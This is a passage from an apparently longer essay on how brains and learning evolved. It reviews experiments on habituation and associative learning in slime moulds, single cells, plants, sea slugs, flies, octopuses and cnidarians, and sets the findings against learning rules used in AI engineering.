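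Strausfeld, Hou and colleagues, in *The lower Cambrian lobopodian Cardiodictyon resolves the origin of euarthropod brains*, used the fossil *Cardiodictyon* to argue that the first arthropod brains were not divided into segments like the trunk. Budd, Mayer and colleagues (2023), in *Comment on The lower Cambrian lobopodian Cardiodictyon resolves the origin*, called this unsupported and said that the embryos of living velvet worms contradict it. Strausfeld's team rejected the criticism.

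Brains existed by roughly 520 million years ago, even if every supposed fossil brain is a bacterial film. All living arthropods and velvet worms have brains, so their common ancestor almost certainly had one, and the two groups had already separated by the time arthropods appear in early Cambrian rocks. Brains appeared between a few tens of millions and nearly two hundred million years after the first neurons. Like the gap between the first animals and the first neurons, this gap is weak evidence that the step was easy.

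Why then? One explanation is predation. Once some animals hunted others, both sides gained from detecting each other early and reacting fast, and each improvement on one side increased the pressure on the other. Mobility is another. An animal that moves in one direction meets everything with its front end first, so sense organs collect there, and neurons collect near the sense organs. King's College London reports that fossil trails may show animals already choosing between actions. On the third account, oxygen was the limit, because large bodies, fast muscles and nervous tissue all need a lot of it. (Some biologists think that learning itself drove the burst of new animals.)

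These explanations are compatible, and the dates are too rough to tell them apart. Oxygen could have determined how early active hunters could evolve, and hunting could then have favoured brains. Comb jellies are a problem for the explanations other than oxygen, since they swim and hunt with very little brain. Each explanation makes the timing depend on when a brain became worth having, so none of them requires brains to have been difficult to design.

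### What engineers would have to copy

Shorter wiring solves a problem that software doesn't have. Any instruction in a program can read any number in the computer's memory, and every unit in an ordinary layer of an artificial network receives the output of every unit in the layer before, so computers pool information by default. Wiring length does matter in hardware, where moving data takes time and energy, so chip designers also place connected parts close together. The largest AI models run on thousands of chips. Engineers already know how to make those chips work as one machine, but they put a lot of effort into doing it quickly and at a reasonable cost.

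Choosing one action is even simpler. A program that has a score for each action can pick the highest with one line of code and no inhibition. Getting those scores right is a problem of learning, which a central position in the body does nothing to solve.

A circuit's layout can still contain a useful procedure. *Putting the “Biology” Back into “Neurobiology”* describes how flies and mice detect motion. Both split signals from the eye into one pathway for brightening and another for dimming, and deeper cells in each pathway respond to movement in one of four directions. A programmer can copy this procedure without copying any neurons, but it is a fixed calculation with little use outside vision, not a learning algorithm.

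Engineers based the layout of convolutional networks partly on studies of the visual cortex, and this layout does affect learning. A unit that receives every point of a 1,000-by-1,000 picture needs a million weights, while one that receives a 3-by-3 patch needs only nine, which the network can reuse across the whole picture. With fewer weights to adjust, the network learns from fewer examples. Later networks without this restriction did as well once they had enough pictures to train on, so the layout reduced the data needed but was not indispensable.

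Animals whose brains enlarged separately suggest that no single large-scale layout is essential, at least up to the level of tool use, so engineers may not be missing one that more data can't replace. Crows lack the six-layered cortex of mammals, and the octopus brain, which surrounds the gullet, resembles neither a crow's nor a mammal's. All three could have inherited something smaller, such as the cell types that Tomer and colleagues traced to their common ancestor, or the rules by which synapses change.

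## Learning without neurons in slime moulds, single cells and plants

Some organisms without neurons seem to learn. If they do, some learning rules don't depend on neurons, and engineers have less reason to worry about how hard neurons were to evolve. The evidence is good for habituation, but for associative learning it is either old and disputed or very new.

### What else could explain the change

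An organism that stops responding to a repeated touch may be tired rather than have learned to ignore it. Experimenters can check for tiredness with a harder touch or a different stimulus. The organism's sensors may instead have become less sensitive, as our noses do in a smelly room. This sensory adaptation usually wears off soon after the stimulus stops, so experimenters test again after a delay. In a single cell, the distinction between sensory adaptation and learning is partly a matter of convention, because a receptor that stays less responsive for hours could itself be the memory.

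To demonstrate associative learning, researchers have to rule out general arousal. A shock can make an organism respond more to everything for a while, so if it responds to a tone that was repeatedly paired with a shock, that doesn't prove it linked the two. The best control is to give other organisms the same number of tones and shocks at unrelated times. If they don't respond to the tone, arousal can't explain the response in the organisms that received the pairings.

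*Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (Gershman, Balbi and colleagues, 2021) describes a 1940 experiment in which paramecia, single-celled pond organisms, got faster at escaping from a narrow tube by swimming downwards. They seemed to have learned which action brought relief. In 1994 Hinkle and Wood tried a similar test on another single-celled organism, *Stentor*, and found that the cells swam downwards more often even when the exit was at the top. The 1940 result may therefore not show that paramecia learned how to escape.

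### Slime moulds and bitter bridges

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single giant cell with many nuclei, creeps about in search of food. Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour (2016) made slime moulds cross a bridge of agar jelly once a day to reach a fresh patch of food. *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba* describes the procedure. Some bridges were plain, and others contained quinine, a bitter substance that repels the moulds. The moulds were clearly reluctant to cross the quinine on the first day, but they became less reluctant over five days. The same happened with caffeine.

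The researchers then switched the chemicals. Moulds that had got used to quinine still avoided caffeine, and vice versa. According to *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on the species, this rules out fatigue and a general loss of sensitivity. Another team reports in *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network* that its moulds habituated to quinine after four days of training, so the result doesn't depend on one laboratory.

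The memory may be partly the quinine itself. The same team cites evidence that the mould absorbs the chemical during training and that retaining it is important for habituation. This would help explain why the habituation survives when a trained mould fuses with another from the same clone. A leftover chemical can count as a memory if it changes later behaviour in a useful way, but it can record only exposure to that chemical.

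To test whether slime moulds could keep track of time, Saigusa and colleagues (2008) exposed them to three cold, dry spells an hour apart. The moulds slowed down each time, and many slowed down again when the next spell was due, although the air stayed warm. Scientific American's *Can a Cell Remember?* describes this as learning to anticipate. *Anticipation of periodic events influences cell motility in amoeba proteus* reports that a much smaller cell similarly slowed down before regular flashes of blue light.

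An organism can anticipate a rhythm without linking one event to another. Saigusa and colleagues suggested that the mould contains many chemical cycles with different natural periods. Hourly cold would synchronise the cycles with periods of about an hour, and they would keep peaking together for a while after the cold stopped. The mould would then have stored the interval between cold spells, but not any event that predicts them.

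### What *Stentor* does when something disturbs it

*Stentor* is a trumpet-shaped single cell about a millimetre long that anchors itself to pond debris and filters food from the water. In 1906 the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings reported that when he kept irritating *Stentor roeseli*, it bent away, changed the beating of its cilia, contracted, and finally let go and swam off. Later researchers couldn't reproduce this, but they had used a different species, *Stentor coeruleus*, which prefers to swim.

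Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019), in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, filmed the same species Jennings had used as they released pulses of plastic beads nearby. In all 44 cases where a cell detached, it had contracted first, and in 30 of them it had also bent away or changed how its cilia beat. Of 44 cells that showed both one of these milder responses and a contraction, 40 began with the milder response. Few cells went through the whole series, but Jennings was evidently right about the order.

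This is weaker evidence of learning than of complex behaviour. Dexter and colleagues distinguish it from habituation and conditioning. After each contraction a cell had about an even chance of detaching, however many times it had contracted before, so that choice needs no memory. The bead mixture also contained sodium azide, a poison. The researchers couldn't rule out that the cells were reacting to the poison building up, which would mean the irritation was getting worse.

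The better evidence comes from *Stentor coeruleus*, the supposedly wrong species. It contracts when someone taps its dish, and after many taps it largely stops, though a hard enough tap still makes it contract. In *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus*, a preprint with published reviews, researchers gave cells 60 taps, let them rest for one to five hours, and gave them 60 more. They tested 100 cells at each of 12 combinations of tapping rate and rest time. The cells generally habituated faster the second time. The amount their responses had recovered did not reliably predict how much faster they habituated, which suggests that the cell keeps at least two memories, one longer-lasting than the other.

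UCSF's *No brain required* (2026) reports that *Stentor* learns using molecular machinery like that in human neurons. Wojciechowska's *Pamięć bez mózgu i neuronów* (2026) reports that this machinery includes calcium and CaMKII, an enzyme that also helps strengthen synapses, and that a cell's daughters keep its memory after it divides. However, similar parts may do a different job in *Stentor*. *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026) found that drugs that stop a cell from making new proteins speed up habituation, the opposite of their effect in animals.

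### How a chemical circuit habituates

A cell can habituate with very little chemistry. Suppose a tap activates a receptor, the receptor triggers a response, and the response produces an inhibitor that weakens later responses. The inhibitor has to last longer than the response, or it will have gone before the next tap. If S is the strength of the tap and I is the amount of inhibitor, the response could be

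R = S/(1 + I)

Suppose taps of strength 10 come one minute apart. Each response of size R adds R/10 units of inhibitor, and a fifth of the inhibitor breaks down each minute.

| Tap | Inhibitor before the tap | Response | Inhibitor after the tap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 5.6 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 1.08 | 4.8 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 4.4 | 1.70 |

The response falls quickly and then levels off at about 3.9, because each tap then adds as much inhibitor as breaks down before the next. After 20 minutes of rest, almost all the inhibitor has gone and the next response is 9.8. If the taps come every two minutes, more inhibitor breaks down between them and the fourth response is 5.4. If the fourth tap is twice as strong, the response is 8.9. So this circuit reproduces recovery with rest, stronger habituation to frequent taps, and a large response to a harder tap.

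It can also explain the slime moulds' behaviour with quinine and caffeine, depending on where the inhibitor acts. An inhibitor that blocks only the quinine receptor leaves the response to caffeine at 10, while one that acts on the movement machinery lowers both responses. The experiments therefore suggest that the change in the mould occurs at a point before the two pathways merge.

The circuit can't explain why *Stentor* learns faster the second time, because no trace of the earlier taps remains once the inhibitor is gone. A second, slower chemical could account for the faster learning by making each response produce more inhibitor. If it doubled production, the second response in the series would be 3.8 instead of 5.6.

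Eckert and colleagues (2024) modelled habituation more realistically, using plausible biochemical reactions. *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales* (2026) describes a screen of such circuits, several of which showed many of the standard features of habituation at once. *Optimal information gain at the onset of habituation to repeated stimuli* (2023) models a receptor, a readout and a slow store, and concludes that a system gets the most information about its surroundings when feedback is moderate. With too little feedback it keeps reacting to old information, and with too much it misses new events.

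People remember more when they spread out their study, and Kukushkin and colleagues (2024) found a comparable spacing effect in human cells that are not neurons. Four three-minute chemical pulses, ten minutes apart, switched on a memory-related gene signal more strongly and for longer than a single twelve-minute pulse. *Consciousness emerges from temporal integration across biological scales* attributes the difference to a pathway involving the proteins ERK and CREB, which neurons use to form lasting memories. A simple pathway could produce this result if it responded mainly to the start of a pulse and then needed a few minutes to reset. *Engineering Basal Cognition* proposes small genetic circuits that would show the effect. The spacing effect is a real similarity to animal memory, but the cells had nothing to predict and no behaviour to change.

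### Whether a single cell can learn an association

In the 1950s the psychologist Beatrice Gelber tried to teach paramecia that a wire meant food. She lowered a wire into their dish for 15 seconds at a time and coated it with bacteria, which they eat, on every third trial. When she later lowered a clean wire, more of them clung to it than before. Paramecia that had met only clean wires showed no such change. The effect lasted at least three hours if she spaced out the trials, but not if she ran them close together.

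Gelber's critics thought bacteria had come off the wire and stayed in the water near it. She replied that she routinely stirred the dish between trials. Katz and Deterline then repeated her experiment and got the same result, but the effect disappeared when they stirred the dish vigorously and tested again.

Gershman and colleagues think that this could still have been learning. In experiments on animals, a signal loses its effect if food becomes just as likely without it, and stirring spread the bacteria around the dish, so the wire no longer predicted food. They also quote a sympathetic reviewer who pointed out that a well-trained rat might not run its maze either if someone had just shaken it. Both replies are possible, but one stirring would give a cell that learns like an animal very little experience of finding food away from the wire, and leftover bacteria explain the result more simply.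 *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a “Swimming Neuron”* gives more weight to the critics and says that many of the old studies lacked proper controls. Gershman and colleagues find Gelber's evidence convincing, but it seems better to call it unresolved.

Stronger evidence comes from a 1979 experiment in which Hennessey and colleagues paired a vibration with an electric shock, and paramecia came to avoid the vibration. Paramecia that received the two at unrelated times didn't, which counts against general arousal as the explanation. Scientific American reports that the memory lasted at least 24 hours, that it faded if the vibration was repeated without a shock, and that the cells apparently distinguished vibrations of 300 and 500 hertz. But other experiments with shock or heat gave inconsistent results.

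Amoebae may be able to do something similar. They normally crawl towards the negative side of an electric field. In *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae*, De la Fuente, Bringas and colleagues (2019) paired the field with an attractive peptide on the positive side, and afterwards many of the cells moved towards the positive side even without the peptide. *Cell Motility and Cancer* reports that the researchers tracked more than 700 cells of two species and that the new behaviour wore off with time. Much of this evidence comes from one group, so an independent replication would strengthen it considerably.

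In a 2026 preprint, Gershman's group at Harvard reported the first evidence of associative learning in *Stentor*. The cells received a weak tap and then a strong one a second later, every 45 seconds, according to Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff*. They became more likely to contract at the weak tap at first, then less likely, presumably because they were habituating. Rambler's *Одноклеточный организм без мозга оказался способен к условным рефлексам* reports that the early rise didn't occur when the cells received only weak taps.

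That comparison shows that the strong taps mattered, but it doesn't show whether their timing did. A strong tap could make a cell contract more readily at any weak tap for the next minute or so. A better comparison would use cells that receive just as many strong taps, but at times unrelated to the weak ones. If the rise disappears in those cells and other laboratories find the same, this would be some of the best evidence yet that a cell can learn an association.

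### Mimosas and peas

*Mimosa pudica*, the sensitive plant, folds its leaflets when touched. This probably protects them, but folded leaflets catch less light. *Habituation as optimal filtering* notes that the plant reopens during rain even though drops keep hitting it. Gagliano and colleagues (2014) repeatedly dropped potted mimosas about 15 cm onto a soft base. The plants soon stopped folding their leaflets when dropped, but still folded them when shaken. Some of the reduced response to drops lasted almost a month. The response to shaking shows that the leaflets could still fold, but shaking may have been a stronger stimulus, so this doesn't fully rule out fatigue. A month is very long for fatigue or ordinary sensory adaptation, though, so habituation is the most likely explanation.

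Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016) made a bolder claim about peas in *Learning by Association in Plants*. They grew seedlings in Y-shaped mazes and trained them for three days. A fan blew from one arm, and then a light, which attracts peas, shone from either the same arm or the opposite one. In the final test they used only the fan, which influenced which arm the trained plants grew into but had no effect on untrained plants. Training some plants with the light opposite the fan was a good control, because a tendency to grow towards wind can't explain growth away from it.

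Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the experiment with more plants and found no such effect. Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, called his protocol unsuitable for testing the claim. Markel (2020), in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, compared the two set-ups and argued that the differences couldn't explain his result.

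The evidence from the peas is in doubt, although *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* suggests that disputes over plant intelligence are mostly about interpretation. *Debunking a myth* cites a review of experiments on association in plants, many from the 1960s, which found mixed results and no replicated positive ones. Plants can probably habituate, but there is no good reason yet to think they can learn associations.

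### Why one cell can store so few associations

Slime moulds, ciliates such as *Stentor*, and plants split from our lineage before animals evolved. Either the ancestor we share with them could already habituate, or habituation evolved several times. Neither would be surprising, because habituation requires only a chemical that weakens a response and remains after the response ends, which a programmer can reproduce in two lines of code.

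Associations need more storage. Suppose an organism can detect 100 cues and perform 20 actions. It might then have to learn any of 2,000 links between them. Molecules inside a cell drift and mix, so each link would need its own kind of molecule or its own closed-off compartment. A brain can use the same few molecules at 2,000 synapses because each synapse is in a different place. The experiments are consistent with this. Even on a generous reading, the cells learned one link, or perhaps to tell two tones apart, although the researchers rarely tried to teach them more.

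Storing memories in molecules could be a way round this limit. Gershman and colleagues discuss proposals that cells do this in RNA sequences or in chemical marks on DNA, where a position along the molecule could serve as an address. They cite an estimate that computing with spikes uses about ten trillion times as much energy as computing with molecules inside a cell. If neurons store memories this way, brains may do more than can be inferred from their synapses, and estimates of the computing power needed to match them could be too low. But nobody knows how a cell would record experience in these molecules, or read it back in time to act.

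Software doesn't have the single cell's storage problem. Each weight in an artificial network has its own address in the computer's memory, so the same short learning rule can adjust billions of them without mixing them up.

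## How animals form associations, from molecules to behaviour

In an animal with neurons, learning can change one synapse and leave its neighbours as they were. Biologists have traced this process most fully in *Aplysia*, a large sea slug with only about 20,000 neurons in its central nervous system. The slug pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. Some sensory neurons from the siphon connect directly to motor neurons that move the gill, so researchers can measure a single synapse before and after the animal learns.

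### From a shock to a stronger synapse

In 1983 Eric Kandel and three colleagues touched slugs on the siphon just before shocking them on the tail. These slugs later reacted more strongly to a touch than slugs that had received touches and shocks at separate times, only touches, or only shocks (Kandel 2012, *The molecular biology of memory*). In another version, the researchers touched two places but paired only one with the shock, and only the response to touch at that place grew. General arousal can't explain this, because it would have increased both responses.

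The strengthening happens in five steps.

1. The touch makes a sensory neuron fire, and calcium flows into it.
2. The shock makes other neurons release the chemical serotonin onto the sensory neuron.
3. Serotonin activates an enzyme, adenylyl cyclase, that makes cyclic AMP, a small molecule that carries signals inside cells. Calcium makes the enzyme respond more strongly, so a neuron that has just fired produces more cyclic AMP.
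4. Cyclic AMP binds to another enzyme, protein kinase A (PKA), and releases its active parts.
5. PKA modifies potassium channels and the machinery that releases neurotransmitter. The sensory neuron then releases more transmitter whenever it fires, so the next touch has a bigger effect on the motor neuron.

Researchers tested this chain by starting it partway through. Injecting either cyclic AMP or the active part of PKA into the sensory neuron increased transmitter release without any serotonin. Changes in the motor neuron also contribute to the learning.

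The association depends on the third step. A shock alone releases serotonin and strengthens the synapse somewhat, which makes the slug jumpier in general (this is called sensitisation). Pairing the shock with a touch amplifies the same process. So once animals could sensitise, learning an association may have required little more than an enzyme that also responded to calcium.

One training trial produces a memory that lasts minutes, while repeated, spaced trials produce one that lasts days or weeks. Long-term memory requires new proteins. After repeated doses of serotonin, PKA and a partner enzyme move into the cell's nucleus, where PKA activates CREB-1, a protein that switches on genes. The partner enzyme counteracts CREB-2, which keeps those genes off. Once active, the genes help the neuron grow more synaptic connections.

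Researchers tested the role of CREB-1 by growing sensory and motor neurons together in a dish and injecting pieces of DNA that bound to CREB-1 and kept it away from the genes. This eliminated the long-term strengthening but left the short-term strengthening normal. When CREB-2 was removed, a single dose of serotonin strengthened the synapse for days instead of the usual minutes.

CREB-2 therefore helps to determine which experiences the slug remembers, which makes it part of the learning algorithm as well as the chemistry. A programmer could copy this effect by giving each connection two strengths, a fast one that fades within minutes and a slow one that grows only after several spaced increases.

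### Flies that could not learn

In the 1970s Seymour Benzer and his students looked for mutant fruit flies that learned poorly, without targeting any particular gene. By 1981 they had found that most of the mutants had faults in the cyclic AMP pathway, which *Aplysia* also uses. The mutants were bad at sensitisation as well as at learning associations, which supports the idea that associative learning is built on sensitisation.

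The order of events also matters. *Event Timing in Associative Learning* (Yarali, Nehrkorn and colleagues, 2012) describes flies that avoid a smell if it came before a shock in training, but approach it if it came after the shock had ended. The smell raises calcium in neurons called Kenyon cells, and the shock causes dopamine to be released onto them. Both signals act on the enzyme adenylyl cyclase.

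Yarali and colleagues simulated the enzyme and found that it could account for both kinds of learning on its own. In their model, which *Trace conditioning in insects* also describes, calcium speeds up both the formation and the break-up of the enzyme's active form. If the calcium comes just before the dopamine signal, it mostly speeds up formation, and the cell makes more cyclic AMP. If it comes just after, it mostly speeds up the break-up, and the cell makes less. Because this is a simulation, it doesn't show that flies actually work this way.

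### The NMDA receptor

Adenylyl cyclase combines a neuron's activity with a chemical signal from elsewhere. The NMDA receptor instead responds when the two neurons on either side of a synapse are active together. It needs the transmitter glutamate and also a raised voltage, because a magnesium ion plugs its channel at the resting voltage. When the channel opens, calcium flows in and starts a chain of reactions that can strengthen the synapse. Biologists call lasting strengthening of this kind long-term potentiation, or LTP.

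Suppose the taste of food makes a neuron fire, but the sound of a bell has only a weak effect on it. When the bell rings alone, glutamate reaches the bell's synapse but the magnesium stays in place. When the bell rings as the food arrives, the taste raises the neuron's voltage, the magnesium leaves and the bell's synapse grows stronger. After enough repetitions, the bell alone can make the neuron fire. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed a rule like this in 1949, so biologists call learning that depends on joint activity Hebbian.

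Some invertebrates also have this receptor. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* reports LTP that depends on it at the *Aplysia* synapse between sensory and motor neurons. The roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, needs an NMDA receptor gene to link a chemical in its surroundings with repeated taps on its dish. *Mechanisms of plasticity in a Caenorhabditis elegans mechanosensory circuit* reports that the worm can get used to the taps without that gene. We would expect this if the receptor registers that two things happened together.

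### One formula for many synapses

Most of these mechanisms are approximately versions of one formula:

Δw = η × x × y × M

Here Δw is the change in the synapse's strength, η is the learning rate, x is the activity of the sending (presynaptic) neuron, y is the activity of the receiving (postsynaptic) neuron, and M is a modulating signal such as serotonin or dopamine. Researchers call this a three-factor rule because they count x, y and M as factors but not η, which is a constant.

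Suppose a synapse has a strength of 0.30 and the learning rate is 0.1. If the sending neuron's activity x is 1, the receiving neuron's activity y is 0.5 and the modulating signal M is 2, the strength changes by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.10 and rises to 0.40. A neighbouring synapse whose sending neuron was silent doesn't change, because its x is 0. If no modulating signal arrives, M is 0 and neither synapse changes. If M can be negative, a value of −1 weakens the first synapse by 0.05.

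Many real synapses seem to do without one of the factors, which is the same as fixing it at 1.

| Mechanism | Sending neuron's activity | Receiving neuron's activity | Modulating signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitisation in *Aplysia* | Not needed | Not needed | Serotonin |
| Association in *Aplysia*, sensory neuron's side | Amplifies the change | Not needed | Serotonin |
| Smell and shock in flies, in Yarali's model | Needed | Not needed | Dopamine |
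| LTP through NMDA receptors | Needed | Needed | Not needed in the simplest form |

The *Aplysia* mechanism doesn't quite fit the formula, because serotonin has some effect even when the sensory neuron is silent. A closer formula is Δw = η × M × (1 + kx), where k is how strongly calcium boosts the change. If η is 0.1, M is 1 and k is 2, a shock alone (x = 0) strengthens the synapse by 0.1, and a shock paired with a touch (x = 1) strengthens it by 0.3.

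The formula also assumes that everything happens at once, so a late reward can change a synapse only if the synapse keeps a fading trace of its activity. *Trace conditioning in insects* describes a version by Eugene Izhikevich in which the trace forms when the receiving neuron fires within 10 milliseconds after the sending one. Dopamine that arrives one to three seconds later strengthens the synapse in proportion to what remains of the trace. In the example, the trace would start at x × y = 0.5. If it halved every second and the modulating signal came two seconds late, the trace would have fallen to 0.125 and the synapse would gain 0.025 instead of 0.10.

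### How much of the machinery is really shared

Lee, Bailey and colleagues (2008) conclude in *Transcriptional regulation of long-term memory in the marine snail Aplysia* that sea slugs, flies and mice use the same core system of gene control, centred on the protein CREB. The worm *C. elegans* needs its version of CREB for long-term memory but not for short-term memory. These animals are all distantly related bilaterians, so their last common ancestor probably used CREB to make memories last. But the worm needs CREB for long-term habituation as well as for long-term associations, so CREB seems to preserve changes in general rather than being specific to associative learning.

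Behaviour provides a second line of evidence. Bennett (2021), in *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?*, argues that associative learning arose in early bilaterians, partly because distant relatives share its finer details. One of these is blocking. An animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone presented with the light, presumably because the tone adds no information. Bennett lists blocking in flatworms, honeybees, molluscs and mammals. But *Application of a Prediction Error Theory to Pavlovian Conditioning in an Insect* notes that more recent studies failed to establish blocking as a robust effect in honeybees. Even where it is robust, blocking is useful enough that different lineages could have evolved it separately.

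The best-known chemical difference in how animals learn is found in octopuses. *Connectomics of the Octopus vulgaris vertical lobe* reports that this lobe, which is used for learning and memory, contains 25 million neurons, about half of those in the octopus's central nervous system. Its synapses show long-term potentiation (LTP) much like that of vertebrates, but *Cephalopod Behavior* reports that this LTP doesn't depend on NMDA receptors. Nitric oxide, a gas that spreads between cells, may be involved in octopus memory. *Characterization of nitric oxide in Octopus maya nervous system* cites experiments in which blocking nitric oxide production impaired octopuses' memory for things they had seen or touched.

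*Cephalopod Brains* treats the differences between octopus and vertebrate LTP as minor, and leeches give this view some support. A leech's pressure-sensitive and touch-sensitive neurons connect to the same kind of cell, but in the LTP that researchers have studied, only the connections from pressure-sensitive neurons use NMDA receptors. If one animal can have both chemical routes, the octopus may rely on one that its ancestors already had. *Cell type diversity in a developing octopus brain* also found that cells in the vertical lobe resemble the Kenyon cells of flies in the genes they use, including one for part of PKA. Either way, the octopus is encouraging for engineers. Its synapses can strengthen in much the same way as ours without the same receptor, so learning probably doesn't depend on that receptor.

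### Why shared molecules don't show that the algorithm was rare

The simplest explanation for the shared chemistry is that slugs, flies and mice inherited it from a common ancestor that learned with cyclic AMP and CREB. This may well be true, but a single origin gives little evidence of how hard the learning rule was to evolve.

Alternatively, several lineages may have reused chemicals their cells already had. Kandel notes that Earl Sutherland discovered cyclic AMP in 1958 while studying how hormones such as epinephrine (adrenaline) act inside cells, and that biologists first described CREB as a protein that switches on the gene for another hormone. Sea anemones use cyclic AMP to control their stinging cells. Each of these cells can fire only once, so firing without signs of prey risks wasting it. *Learning in Cnidaria* (Cheng, 2021) reviews experiments in which chemicals associated with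 prey raised cyclic AMP in the tentacles and made the cells more likely to sting when something touched them. Cyclic AMP was therefore available to strengthen a cell's response, and evolution could have adapted it for learning more than once, as it repeatedly used opsins in eyes.

Long-term memory involves a gene switch in every animal that biologists have studied closely, perhaps also because there were few alternatives. Most proteins last for hours or days, so a memory that lasts for weeks needs either a supply of new ones, which cells make using their genes, or some structure that outlives them.

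These explanations can all be partly true. The last two make associative learning look easier to evolve, and the first is neutral. None of them requires an improbable evolutionary step, though they don't rule one out in these animals' common ancestor.

### Anemones and jellyfish that learn

Animals outside the bilaterians can help show whether associative learning is older than the last common ancestor of bilaterians or arose more than once. Botton-Amiot, Martinez and Sprecher (2023), in *Associative learning in the cnidarian Nematostella vectensis*, trained small anemones by shining a light on them while giving them a weak electric shock, 20 times in 50 minutes. The shock makes an anemone pull in its tentacles and the mouth end of its body. Ten minutes after training, the researchers switched on the light alone.

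| Training | Share that retracted when the light came on |
|---|---|
| Light and shock together | 72% |
| Light and shock at separate times | 30% |
| None (tested before training) | 19% |
| Light only | 11% |
| Shock only | 8% |

Each group had 36 animals, and whoever scored the recordings didn't know which group an animal came from. The researchers then tracked about 80 animals per group with software that counted a retraction only if the body shortened by more than 10%. The gap was still large, with 49% of the paired group retracting compared with 24% of the unpaired group.

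Botton-Amiot and colleagues kept lights and shocks apart in the unpaired group, whereas Cheng prefers a control that presents them at random times. The unpaired animals could therefore have learned that the light meant no shock was coming, which would exaggerate the difference between the paired and unpaired groups. There is little sign of this, since the unpaired animals retracted more often than untrained ones.

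In a 1975 experiment that did include the random control, J. V. Haralson and his colleagues gave anemones of another species 15 seconds of light and then 5 seconds of shock. These anemones came to fold up at the light, but none of the control groups did. When Cheng checked in 2020, nobody had repeated the experiment, and some sceptics suspected that researchers had tried and not published their failures. The newer study partly answers that doubt. In a 2023 summary, also called *Learning in Cnidaria*, Cheng counts these two experiments as the only solid cases of classical conditioning (learning that one event predicts another) in cnidarians.

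Two months later Jan Bielecki of Kiel University and his colleagues reported that box jellyfish can learn from mistakes. Caribbean box jellyfish hunt among mangrove roots and judge how near a root is by how dark it looks against the water. The team put 12 of them in a round tank with pale grey stripes on its wall, which look like distant roots. Science News' *These brainless jellyfish use their eyes and bundles of nerves to learn* reports that the jellyfish bumped into the wall 1.8 times a minute at first and 0.78 times a minute by the end of a trial of about seven and a half minutes. Their average distance from the wall rose from 2.5 cm to 3.6 cm.

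According to Scientific American's *These Adorable Jellyfish Show Learning Doesn’t Even Require a Brain*, jellyfish in a plain grey tank kept bumping into the wall throughout. This is a useful control, because if the other jellyfish had improved only by becoming tired or cautious after a few knocks, these should have improved too. Jellyfish in a tank with bold black stripes never hit the wall, so they had nothing to learn from.

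The team also removed rhopalia, the small stalks that each hold six eyes and about 1,000 neurons, and showed them pale bars. At first the rhopalia hardly reacted. After the researchers paired the bars with weak electric pulses that imitated a bump, the rhopalia began to produce the signals that normally make a jellyfish swim away. Advanced Science News' *Box jellyfish show surprising ability to learn without a brain* reports that five training sessions were enough, and that nothing changed when the bars and pulses came separately.

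Even so, the sample was only 12 jellyfish and their performance varied a lot, so the neurobiologist Björn Brembs was cautious. Other scientists wanted to know how long the memory lasts, and whether the jellyfish stop avoiding the stripes once the bumps stop. The experiment on isolated rhopalia makes learning the most likely explanation, but a larger study by another laboratory would help confirm it.

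These results count against Bennett's view, published before both 2023 studies, that associative learning began with bilaterians. The common ancestor of cnidarians and bilaterians may have been able to learn associations with only a nerve net, or the two lineages may have evolved the ability separately. Nagayasu Nakanishi, an evolutionary biologist, told Science News that similar mechanisms would suggest a shared origin and very different ones would suggest separate origins. The inference from different mechanisms seems stronger, since separate lineages could easily have reused the same chemicals. Botton-Amiot and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether anemones learn with cyclic AMP, PKA or CREB, and biologists still disagree about whether serotonin and dopamine act as neural signals in cnidarians.

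Comb jellies would be an even better test, because their neurons may have a separate origin from ours. If they could learn associations, associative learning might also have evolved twice. Cheng looked for studies of learning in comb jellies for his 2021 review and found none, not even on habituation. An experiment like the one with anemones would be fairly cheap, and even a clear failure to learn would be informative.

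### What engineers would gain

A programmer can write the three-factor rule in one line. Engineers have also built the rule, or something close to it, into hardware. *Organic Electrochemical Transistors for Neuromorphic Devices and Applications* describes an artificial synapse from 2017 that reproduced a version of Pavlov's experiment. One electrical pulse stood for a bell and another for the sight of food. When the two pulses came close together in time, the synapse grew stronger, until the bell's pulse alone produced the response. Such a rule uses only signals at the synapse, so it could save energy in hardware, but it wouldn't enable a program to learn anything new.

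The rule also can't explain blocking, because it keeps strengthening a synapse for as long as the events coincide, even after the animal has learned to expect the outcome. A fairly easy fix is to make the modulating signal depend on how surprising the outcome was.

Credit assignment is the harder problem. Suppose a network with a middle layer labels a picture of a dog as a cat. Two middle-layer units were active, one pushing the answer towards "cat" and the other towards "dog". A signal of −1 for the error reaches every synapse. With η at 0.1 and all the activities at 1, the rule weakens the active connections into both units by 0.1, although the "dog" unit was pushing towards the correct answer. Backpropagation calculates how each unit affected the answer, so it can weaken the connections into the "cat" unit and strengthen those into the "dog" unit.

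With the three-factor rule, repetition would eventually separate the two units, but very slowly if millions of units shared one signal. *Aplysia* largely avoids this problem in its gill reflex because the synapse that changes connects a sensory neuron directly to a motor neuron. A crow has many layers of neurons between its eyes and its beak, so its brain probably needs more than the slug's rule to learn as well as it does.

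## Unlimited associative learning as a proposed transition

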